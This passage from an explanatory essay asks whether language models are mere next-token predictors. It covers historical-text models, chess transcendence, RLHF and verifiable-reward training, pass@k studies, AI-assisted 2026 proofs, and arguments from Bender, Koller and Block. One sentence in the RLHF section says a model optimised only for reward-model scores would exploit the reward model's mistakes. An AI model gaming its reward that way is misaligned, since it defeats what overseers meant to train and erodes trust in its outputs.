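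To see how the old text itself affected Talkie's performance, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same design and amount of computation. Talkie did about as well as the twin on basic language understanding and handling numbers, but worse on knowledge. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap. Transcription errors may explain some of the rest, because software transcribed the old text from scanned pages. In a separate experiment, training on text transcribed this way was only 30% as efficient as training on text typed by people, or 70% after some automatic cleaning.

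Later facts also got into the training data, probably through misdated documents or modern introductions to old books. Talkie can name the US president in 1936 and some of the laws he signed. It also has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. So an apparent prediction by talkie may only repeat something from its training data.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried to measure such leaks in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913, and asked several models about 1,744 historical events. The chat version of talkie gave the right year and some correct detail for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff, and for none of the 1,025 after it. When the year didn't have to be right, the figures were 53.3% and 0.9%. TypewriterLM did much worse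 on events before its own cutoff. Its better-performing chat version scored 6.2% when the year had to be right and 20.3% when it didn't.

Leaks are therefore rare, but they can be hard to prevent. TypewriterLM had some information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both leaks to publication series that began before 1913. The library had dated some later volumes by the year their series started.

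They also found that the style of a test affects scores. In one standard test, a model chooses the most sensible ending for a description of an everyday activity. When they rewrote the questions in the prose of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. Each model did better on the prose of its own period, but Qwen3-4B still beat TypewriterLM on the historical version, so the amount and quality of its training outweighed the mismatch in style.

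### Could a model from 1911 find general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test, in which a model trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

Text from 1911 contained much of what Einstein used to develop general relativity, though it didn't state the theory. Physicists already had special relativity, mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew of an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. What a body of text contains can mean what it states or what someone could work out from it. A mathematician can prove a new theorem from axioms that have been in print for a century, and AI systems did this too in 2026. But nobody could have deduced the winner of the 1936 election from the newspapers of 1911. A model limited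 to old text can at best assign probabilities to such events.

No one has come close to passing Hassabis's test. Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis was an early attempt at something similar, using a model of 3.3 billion parameters trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it prompts about physics and used a modern model to judge the answers, but had doubts about the apparent insights. One reason for caution is that a judge trained on text about relativity may detect the theory in a vague sentence from which a physicist in 1900 would have learned nothing.

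A related model's training text ends just before Einstein's papers of 1905. According to *GPT-1905*, mhla's description of the model, the text covers Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron, but not special relativity or the photon. The model learned from about 40 billion tokens, around a thousandth of what Alibaba used for Qwen3.

If a model this small fails, we learn very little, because a model of the same size trained on modern text couldn't derive a new theory of gravity either. On a set of difficult school science questions, TypewriterLM scored 28%, barely more than the 25% or so that guessing gives, and talkie scored 36%. Both models were also trained mainly on English text, while Einstein and many of his colleagues published in German. Success would be much more informative, but only if the researchers could rule out leaks of later text into the training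 data, since a single misdated physics textbook could invalidate the result.

Larger models would make the test fairer. Levine and colleagues planned to release a GPT-3-level successor in the summer of 2026. They also estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, which they think would be enough to train a model that matches the first version of ChatGPT. In September 2026, however, *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) still described talkie as one of the largest models of its kind.

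### Playing better than the players

The task of predicting people doesn't limit a model to the ability of the best of them, as the hash function example showed. In chess, a model can surpass the players it imitates for a simpler reason.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records of chess games from Lichess. They did not give the models the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500.

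The researchers then varied the temperature, a number that divides the model's scores before the softmax turns them into probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the model picks moves with the probabilities it learned, and near 0 it almost always picks the most probable move. At the lowest temperature, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500, but at a temperature of 1 they did not surpass the players they were trained on.

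Suppose a position has one good move and four bad ones, and players choose the good move 40% of the time and each bad move 15% of the time. A perfect imitator also plays the good move 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5 this rises to 64%, at 0.25 to 93%, and near 0 to almost 100%. Lowering the temperature has the same effect as letting all the players vote. The good move wins because the wrong votes are split among four moves, even though most players choose a bad one.

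Zhang and colleagues prove that some such change in how the model chooses moves is necessary in their setting. If every player is equally likely to supply the move in any position, exact imitation gives the average quality of the players' moves, which can't exceed the best player's. Lowering the temperature helps only if the players make different mistakes. If 60% of them make the same mistake in a position, the model will make it every time at temperature zero.

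This may explain why the third model never got above 1500. In common positions, the games of players rated up to 1500 showed less variety than those of weaker players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player isn't like a 2000 player who does. Players rated 1500 mostly share the same weaknesses instead.

The improvement also varied by position. Over 100 games, choosing the most probable move raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some positions. That fits the idea that the model gains mainly by avoiding occasional blunders. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

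### Combining what different people know

Later work found other ways for a model to exceed its sources. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) created a network of facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each knew only some of the facts. A language model then trained on paragraphs the experts wrote, which included false statements where an expert's knowledge ran out.

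The first experiment reproduced the voting effect. When each expert was right about only 20% of the facts and their errors were independent, a model trained on 100 experts got over 80% right at a temperature of 0.

Voting doesn't work when most people share a misconception, but a model can still do well if those who know a subject write about it more. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 50% of medical ones correctly, and a doctor does the reverse. On an even mix of questions, each is right 70% of the time. If the lawyer writes 80% of the text about law and the doctor writes 80% of the text about medicine, a model that imitates this text exactly is right 82% of the time on both subjects, which makes it more accurate overall than either person, without changing the sampling temperature. If both wrote equally about everything, the model would be right only 70% of the time.

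In the experiments, the model came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they kept mostly to their own subjects. Combining many people's knowledge in this way is probably the main reason a chatbot can discuss both cryptography and Dostoevsky better than most people can. This gives it a large advantage over any single person, but every answer was already in the training text.

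The hardest test required an answer that no expert had. One expert might know which town a person was born in, and another which country the town is in, while the model had to name the country where the person was born. Its training data included 80,000 two-step facts of this kind, but only ones where a single expert knew both steps. The model could recall nearly all the single facts, but it correctly combined facts from different experts only 34% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer of the right type would have scored 20%. More varied wording in the training text raised the model's score to 37%.

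When the model wrote down the intermediate step first, its accuracy rose to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this makes the problem easier, since each step is then a fact that some expert knew. A model may therefore need to write out its reasoning to reach a fact that follows directly from two things it has learned.

Abreu and colleagues say that their account leaves out the discovery of new skills. In all their experiments, the experts together already had every piece of the answer. The chess program AlphaZero, by contrast, learned by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate, and became stronger than the best earlier chess programs.

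## Are current models still next-token predictors?

Current chatbots still write one token at a time, and they begin as base models trained to predict text. Much of their later training rewards correct or useful answers, even if no one has written them before. The term "next-token predictor" correctly describes how these models write and how their training began, but it leaves out this later training.

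### Three meanings of the phrase

"Next-token predictor" can describe how a model outputs text, one token after another. McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, calls this the "shape" of the mechanism. This shape hardly limits what a model can write, because the chain rule turns any probability distribution over texts into a series of next-token probabilities. For example, a program that multiplied numbers perfectly and printed its results one digit at a time would have the same shape.

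The phrase can also describe how developers trained the base model. In this sense, it remains true after any later training.

Finally, "next-token predictor" can describe what developers selected the final parameters to do. They selected a base model's parameters to give high probability to whatever came next in recorded text, but that is only part of what they selected an assistant's parameters to do. An assistant's probabilities needn't match how often texts continue in a certain way, and GPT-4's became less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

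People often switch between meanings of "next-token predictor" within a single argument. Someone who says "It only outputs the next token, so it can only tell you what people usually write" is using how the model outputs text to draw a conclusion about what its training selected for.

### Demonstrations and preferences

A base model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue with "What is the capital of Spain?", since the question could come from a quiz. Post-training therefore often starts with fine-tuning on demonstrations. People, or another model, write good answers to many requests, and developers train the model to predict those answers. This is still next-token prediction with the cross-entropy loss, but on text that developers chose as examples of the output they want.

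It is often easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, developers turn these preferences into a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to write answers that people would prefer. The usual formula for the reward model is

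P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is 0.73. The reward model is a product of ordinary supervised learning, with pairs of answers as inputs and people's choices as labels.

The language model then writes answers of its own, and the program makes high-scoring ones more probable. A model trained only to get high scores would learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. If β is the weight of the penalty, the best the new model can do is to make the probability of each answer proportional to

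P_old(answer) × e^(r/β)

The old model's probabilities are still a factor in the new model's. If two answers have the same score and one was twice as probable as the other before this training, it should still be twice as probable afterwards.

### Training a model on 17 × 24

For some tasks, a program can check the answer, so no one has to model people's preferences. The program can compare a sum with the right result, run code on test cases or check a formal proof. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

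Suppose a model receives "17 × 24 =" and gives the right answer, 408, a probability of 0.3. It gives 398 a probability of 0.5 and 418 a probability of 0.2. For simplicity, we treat each answer as one token.

In next-token training, the program finds "17 × 24 =" in a text and raises the probability of whatever follows, even if it is 398. In reinforcement learning, the program has the model produce many answers, gives each one a reward of 1 if it equals 408 and 0 otherwise, and changes the parameters to increase the average reward. The average is 0.3 at the start. Its slope with respect to the score of each answer is

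probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

For 408, this is 0.3 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.21. The table compares how strongly each kind of training raises or lowers the scores.

| Answer | Probability | Push from a text with 398 | Push from a text with 408 | Average push from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 0.3 | −0.3 | +0.7 | +0.21 |
| 398 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.15 |
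| 418 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.06 |

Every number in the last column is 0.3 times the number to its left, because 30% of the model's answers are 408 and the program in effect treats each of those as a text to predict. Reinforcement learning therefore still fits the model to data, using the same slopes as before.

But the model generated those data, and an arithmetic check determined which samples were kept, so they are not a record of what people wrote. Even if every web page gave the answer as 398, the last column would be the same, as long as the model still started with these probabilities. As the model improves during training, it also produces different samples, so it has no fixed training distribution to match.

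The two methods also have different optima. If 408 appears in 90% of texts and 398 in the other 10%, a perfect next-token predictor gives 408 a probability of 0.9, while a model that gets the highest possible reward gives it a probability of 1. People still strongly influence the result, since they choose the problems and write the checks used to grade answers.

In practice, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. To multiply 17 by 24, it might write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68 and that the total is 408. According to *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's developers, for example, gave one reward for a correct final answer and another for the right format, and did not grade the reasoning in between. Rewarding a correct answer raises the probability of every token that led to it, including any useless steps, but useful steps should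 appear more often in correct answers.

With this method, the model learns nothing from a problem if all of its answers are wrong, because every reward then equals the average and the update is zero. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, eight attempts have only a 0.8% chance of including a success.

### Two chess programs

McGoldrick compares the two kinds of training to two chess programs. One learns from a large database of grandmasters' games and predicts the move a grandmaster would make. The other is an idealised program that has explored every possible game and picks the move most likely to win. Both output one move at a time, but it would be odd to call the second a "next-move predictor", because it doesn't select moves to match a record of games.

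This example shows that two programs can have the same form of output and be good at different things, but real language models fall between the two. They start from imitation, explore a tiny share of the possible texts and get checkable rewards only on some tasks. McGoldrick also says that this training lets a model learn from ideas that were never in its training data, but researchers disagree about how far that is true.

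### One attempt or hundreds

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, and pass@k for a large k measures how many problems it can solve at all.

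After reinforcement learning, models did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than the version trained with reinforcement learning.

An example with two problems shows how this can happen.

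| Model | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more reliable overall, but it has lost the approach that sometimes solved B. Yue and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a model. Its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but its pass@256 fell. The base model could also solve nearly every problem from a 2024 maths competition that the trained model could solve.

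Base models might outscore trained models by guessing, since hundreds of attempts at a numerical answer will sometimes be right by luck. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school maths problems that the models had solved. The base model had solved 25 of these problems and gave valid reasoning at least once for 24 of them. The trained model did so for 23 of the 25 it had solved. They found the same pattern in programming, where passing all the tests by guessing is almost impossible.

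They also checked how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model, and found that the base model was quite likely to write such solutions itself. They checked this on only two problems, but the evidence as a whole strongly suggests that the training they studied mostly made models better at things they could already do occasionally.

Distillation had a different effect. In distillation, developers train a model on worked solutions written by a stronger one, in this case DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model beat its base model however many attempts each was allowed. Distillation is next-token prediction on another model's text, so imitation added abilities in this comparison, contrary to what you might expect from the chess programs. But it could do so only because a stronger model already existed to imitate.

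### When better steps become new abilities

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, reports the argument that reinforcement learning never introduces token choices outside the base model's distribution, and so can only sharpen the model's selection among the choices already there. Strictly speaking, no token is outside that distribution, because the softmax gives every token a positive probability. A base model therefore has some chance of writing any text at all, including a proof that no one has found. Whether reinforcement learning adds anything new depends on how small that chance is.

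Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a base model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. With 1,024 attempts, it has a 0.1% chance of solving it at least once, so reinforcement learning on this problem would almost never have a correct answer to reward. On problems with five such steps, the model succeeds 3% of the time, so it can learn from those successes. If this training raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will then solve the 20-step problem 12% of the time.

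This would count as a new ability by the measure that Yue and colleagues used, even though training only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning works this way, combining smaller tasks that the base model could solve into long chains of reasoning that it lacked. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that training on problems in a suitable order can take a model beyond what its base model could do. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) notes experiments in which models learned to combine skills from their earlier training, but says it is unclear how far they can learn completely new ones.

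Studies of what changes inside the models also reach different conclusions. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracked patterns of internal activity during training and scored how closely each was tied to reasoning. Thirteen patterns scored about zero early on and clearly above zero by the end, and the paper takes this as evidence that training built something new. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined how models represent errors in arithmetic and concluded that training changed their outputs without reshaping those representations. Both could be right, because they examined different things. A new internal pattern also doesn't by itself show that the model can solve a new problem.

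*What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) repeated the comparison over many attempts and again found that the curves cross. Reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 percentage points, while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. On a test of 30 problems, that fall would be a single problem, so it is weak evidence of lost ability, and the lack of a gain at pass@64 is more informative.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) points out that base models already have habits such as going back to correct a mistake. It tests rival explanations of what reinforcement learning adds by intervening on a base model as it works on hard competition problems, and concludes that reinforcement learning contributes a few decisions that the base model would not make. These decisions are few, but even one can determine whether a long solution succeeds.

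The effect of reinforcement learning probably depends on the problems. According to the review of reward models, it makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve and may add new behaviour near the edge of its competence. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result. Greater reliability is also valuable in itself. If no one can check the answers, a model that is right once in 256 attempts is of little use, because you can't tell which attempt to believe.

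### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, thinks imitating text is the wrong foundation for intelligence. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that a language model learns what a person would say, whereas an animal learns what will happen when it acts. He also said that next-token prediction gives a system no goal in the world, so it has no basis for judging whether it acted well or badly. He would rather build systems that keep learning from the results of their own actions.

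Patel answered that imitation can give a model a starting point from which it then learns by experience. One reason to agree is that a model can't learn from rewards it never earns. A network with random parameters and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would write a particular ten-token solution only about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. AlphaZero could start without human games because even random play in chess sometimes ends in a win.

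Checkable rewards also answer part of the objection, since they give a model something to get right besides matching the text. Sutton distinguished mathematics, where a system can work out the consequences of its assumptions, from the physical world, which it has to learn about from experience. His objection is stronger for the physical world. Most chatbots' parameters also stay fixed while people use them, so they don't learn in the way he has in mind. Neither point shows that a system that begins with imitation can't add that kind of learning later.

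An online essay, *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence*, makes a different argument against using prediction as the foundation for training. A model trained to predict all recorded chess games has to learn how weak players blunder as well as how strong ones win. The records take up several gigabytes, while the chess program Stockfish fits into 3 or 4 megabytes, so most of what the model learns doesn't help it win. The essay concludes that such models will keep failing on new and difficult problems, and that training on human feedback can't fix this.

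Learning all this does use up capacity, but a model that can imitate both weak and strong players can still play well if later training favours the winning moves. The essay also appeals to the no-free-lunch theorem, but no one needs a model to be good at every possible problem.

### The proofs of 2026

The essay's prediction about difficult problems has already failed in mathematics. One example concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing values for n true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of logical conditions. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ checks. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that no method could be fundamentally faster, because the time must grow at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero.

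Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. An exponent of √n, for example, would give 2¹⁰⁰ instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ for 10,000 variables. The algorithm also counts how many choices satisfy the conditions. An internal Claude model found the core of it on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The result has a formal proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

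People did much more to guide the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released on November 20. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which controls how evenly the prime numbers are spread. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account. Alpöge had Claude work with him on combining two ideas from a simpler setting, one of which was already new, and guided their work to the right analogous situation. Claude then supplied a long series of steps, including one that Alpöge thought would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Alpöge writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

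The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement, dozens of people compiled the code, and several separate programs checked the proof. Rubinstein ran another set of checks and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

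These results refute the claim that systems built on next-token training can't produce new knowledge. Both proofs use a great deal of published mathematics, as new proofs usually do, but no one had drawn these conclusions from it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that mathematicians had long assumed that the Riemann hypothesis was true, so only the argument was new. The 3-SAT result is the clearer counterexample because many published papers had assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and repeating the usual view would have led to the conclusion that no such algorithm exists.

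These results don't show what next-token training can achieve alone, because the systems included much more. An earlier result related to the Riemann hypothesis illustrates how much more. According to Anthropic, a staff member who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When asked to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which wrote hundreds of Python programs and ran thousands of numerical checks. It found a new lower bound, using 31 million output tokens in all.

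Searching on this scale is useful when a program can reject the failures, as it can in mathematics and programming. Williams warns that the ability behind these proofs may not extend far beyond those fields, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

To find out what next-token training contributed, researchers would have to give the base model the same problem, tools and 14 million tokens, and then repeat the run with the post-trained model. If the base model also found the 3-SAT algorithm, post-training would not have been necessary to find it. If the base model failed, researchers would still need to determine whether it lacked the mathematical ideas or only the tendency to keep working on one problem for that long.

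## Does calling a model a statistical classifier settle what it knows?

A language model ends in a classifier over tokens, and it learned its probabilities mostly from text. Neither fact settles what it knows, because neither determines what the network computes to produce those probabilities. Good answers don't settle the question either, since a machine could in principle look them up. Experiments can answer part of it, and the rest depends on what people mean by "know".

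### An argument in four steps

People who call a language model a mere statistical classifier often have an argument like this in mind:

1. A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, and it learned to do so from text.
2. A system like that has only statistics about the order of words.
3. Having only such statistics isn't knowing anything.
4. So a language model knows nothing.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true. The first premise correctly describes a text-only base model, but it leaves out post-training and the fact that many current models also learn from images.

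The claim that a language model "has only statistics about the order of words" can mean two things. It can mean that the model had nothing else to learn from, which is true of a base model trained only on text. It can also mean that the finished model contains only a record of which words follow which. Othello-GPT is a counterexample to this second claim. It learned only from the order of moves, yet when researchers changed a disc in its internal representation of the board, it predicted the moves that were legal on the changed board.

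Step 3 has the same ambiguity. A bare record of word order, like the one Shannon sampled by hand from a book, doesn't seem to amount to knowledge about the things the words describe. But if the phrase refers to what the model learned from, step 3 means that nothing could get knowledge from word order, however much it worked out from it. That claim needs its own argument. Without one, the four steps look convincing only because the phrase changes meaning partway through.

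### The octopus

The best-known argument that word order can't be enough is in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by Bender and Koller (2020). They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the things outside language that speakers want to get across. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it.

In their story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at finding patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

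The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, so it can only reuse something B said in reply to similar messages, such as "Cool idea, great job!" A accepts this, but all of its meaning comes from A. Finally, a bear chases A, who has a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus can't help.

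In Bender and Koller's second example, a model learns from all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but never sees what any program does when it runs. Then someone asks it to run one. Bender and Koller call this test ridiculous and say that is their point. The text of the programs doesn't contain what the model would need, so more text of the same kind wouldn't help.

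The argument is persuasive about coconuts, since the octopus couldn't pick one out of a pile of fruit and more messages seem unlikely to change that. But Bender and Koller also used the argument to predict what models couldn't do. They had GPT-2 continue "Three plus five equals" five times, and it never produced eight. They argued that such sums were beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. GPT-3, a model of that kind, came out the same year and added two-digit numbers almost perfectly when given a few examples in the prompt.

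Bender and Koller discuss a weakness in their Java example. Code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify what a program should output for a given input. They accept that a model could learn the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. The model would then have partial "grounding", a connection to something outside the text. But unit tests are text like the rest of the code. A model that has to predict the expected output in a test can lower its loss by working out what the program does, even if its developers haven't equipped it to recognise tests. Text can contain information about what programs do, just as it can contain the results of experiments.

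Their claim is also narrower than many people who repeat it think. It covers systems trained only to predict strings, so it doesn't directly apply to current assistants, which also learn from people's judgements and often from pictures.

### Parrots and beliefs

The sceptical view's slogan, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. "Stochastic" means random, and the phrase describes a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to what they mean. In a 2026 post, *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender describes the phrase as one of several attempts to make the point vivid.

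Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) point out in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that calling a model a parrot is a different claim from calling it a next-word predictor. Parrots copy sounds and don't predict words, while a mechanism that predicts words might use their meanings to do it.

Grzankowski and colleagues quote the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who calls it "an engineering fact" that next-token prediction is what a language model does. A careful sceptic can argue from this that knowing "Paris" is likely to come after "The capital of France is" means knowing a fact about text, which isn't the same as knowing that Paris is the capital of France. Next-token training doesn't distinguish sentences in a novel from sentences in an atlas. A person who believes something about France can check it, argue about it and give it up if it's wrong. A model on its own has nothing outside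 its text to check against, so it contains facts only in the way that an encyclopedia does.

This argument applies to the bare model and leaves open the possibility that a larger system built around it might do better. A chatbot that looks up sources and corrects itself has some contact with evidence, and a robot with cameras has more. Whether the argument applies to such a system therefore depends largely on what the system does when evidence contradicts its output, which people can test.

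### Levels of description

A low-level description of a system rules out an ability only if someone also shows that nothing fitting that description could have it. Sceptics often skip this step when they move from "it only predicts tokens" to "it can't reason" or "it can't know". Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). A piano can produce harmony even though it is a set of hammers that strike strings, and people can reason with brains made of cells that fire.

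Such demonstrations exist. Using complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, researchers have proved that a transformer can't solve certain step-by-step problems in a single pass, though it may be able to if it writes out the intermediate steps. The proof depends on details of the network that the phrase "next-token predictor" leaves out. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, add that the fallacy is to mistake the objective a system was trained on for a complete description of what it does.

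Grzankowski and colleagues ask why a sceptic would stop at describing the model as a token predictor. At a lower level the model only does arithmetic, so a stricter sceptic could say that it doesn't predict tokens either. Hardly anyone says this, because training adjusts the model's numbers until it predicts tokens well. Post-training then adjusts them until it answers questions well, so by the same reasoning it is a question answerer.

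Grzankowski and colleagues think an assistant is like Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy after children played with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds to suit them. By contrast, they say WD-40 is still a water displacer. Plenty of people use it as a lubricant, but there is little sign that its maker ever changed the basic product for that purpose.

Grzankowski and colleagues also compare the "just next-token" view with the gene's-eye view in biology, which explains evolution entirely by selection among genes. Some genes spread by making extra copies of themselves even though this damages the genome they belong to. Biologists can't explain such cases by looking at genes alone, because selection also acts to keep the whole genome working. Similarly, a model assembles a text from tokens, but to explain why the text is a sensible answer, we need the relations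 the model has learned among many tokens. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so that doesn't explain why the baseball model can't tell you how to whisk an egg.

A defender of the "just next-token" view can easily reply that the two models saw different training text. That is correct, but it already goes beyond the claim that the models predict tokens. The argument about function has a more serious gap, because showing that a system is for answering questions doesn't show that it knows the answers. A telephone directory's function is to answer questions about people's numbers, but few of us would say that it knows them.

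In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the point about levels by comparing models to people. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about either. Many neuroscientists also think that brains learn by predicting their next sensory input, a theory called predictive coding. On this theory, a child learns to add partly because adding helps the child predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". If the theory is right, learning by prediction doesn't rule out thinking, because people learn that way and can think.

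Alexander also describes a study by Anthropic researchers of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. This is next-token prediction, because the line break is itself a token. The model represents the number of characters in the line so far as a position on a twisted curve in a six-dimensional space. It then compares this count with the expected line length by a kind of rotation, and nobody could have worked out either step from the description "next-token prediction".

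The comparison with evolution works even if predictive coding turns out to be wrong about brains. But none of these replies shows that a model knows anything. We can't infer that a stone knows nothing from the fact that it is a collection of atoms, since people are collections of atoms too, but the stone still knows nothing.

### A machine that looks everything up

Inferring knowledge from good answers is just as risky. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) imagines programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side's replies are always sensible. To keep those replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a listed conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After each further sentence from the questioner, it does the same with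 the listed conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far.

The machine responds sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun.

Block uses a story about chess to answer the objection that he is simply giving "intelligent" a new meaning, one that depends on internal processes. Jones plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves into the game against the other. When you find out, you stop giving Jones credit for the chess, but you haven't changed what you mean by intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's verbal behaviour, rather than its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. This disagreement matters less than it might for language models, because researchers can study both their behaviour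 and their internal processes.

A language model can't be Block's machine. At Shannon's estimate of about one bit per letter, there are roughly 2⁴⁰⁰, or 10¹²⁰, possible 100-token passages of ordinary English. A table with a reply to each of them would need far more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, about 10⁸⁰. Millière and Buckner also cite evidence that models write text absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount.

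A model could still look up some of its answers, especially to common questions. A 2023 experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues shows how researchers can tell looking up an answer from calculating it. They studied a small transformer that learned to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 gives 37. At first it correctly answered the sums it had trained on and got most others wrong, as a lookup table would. After much more training, it fairly suddenly got the others right too. By then it was representing the numbers as rotations around a circle and combining the rotations to add them.

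On the training sums, the answers were the same before and after this change. Only new sums, or a look inside, could reveal it.

Block's argument allows for the second stage. He expected that if anyone built an intelligent machine, it would have general ways of learning and solving problems, and he said its intelligence would then be its own.

### Four accounts of knowledge

People disagree about what knowing is, and much of the argument about language models comes from using different accounts without saying so.

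| Account of knowing a fact | What it requires | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable true answers | Getting the fact right across the situations where it matters | New questions and new wordings |
| Usable representation | Internal information about the fact that guides what the system does | Probes, and edits to the activations |
| Justified belief | Holding the fact to be true for good reasons | Confidence that tracks accuracy and changes with evidence |
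| Words connected to things | Using words that refer to what the fact is about | A suitable link between the system's words and the world |

Block's machine can pass the test of reliable answers if its programmers got their facts right. It does much worse on the test of justified belief, because what a questioner tells it only determines which stored conversation it follows and gives it no reason to believe anything.

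### Reliable answers

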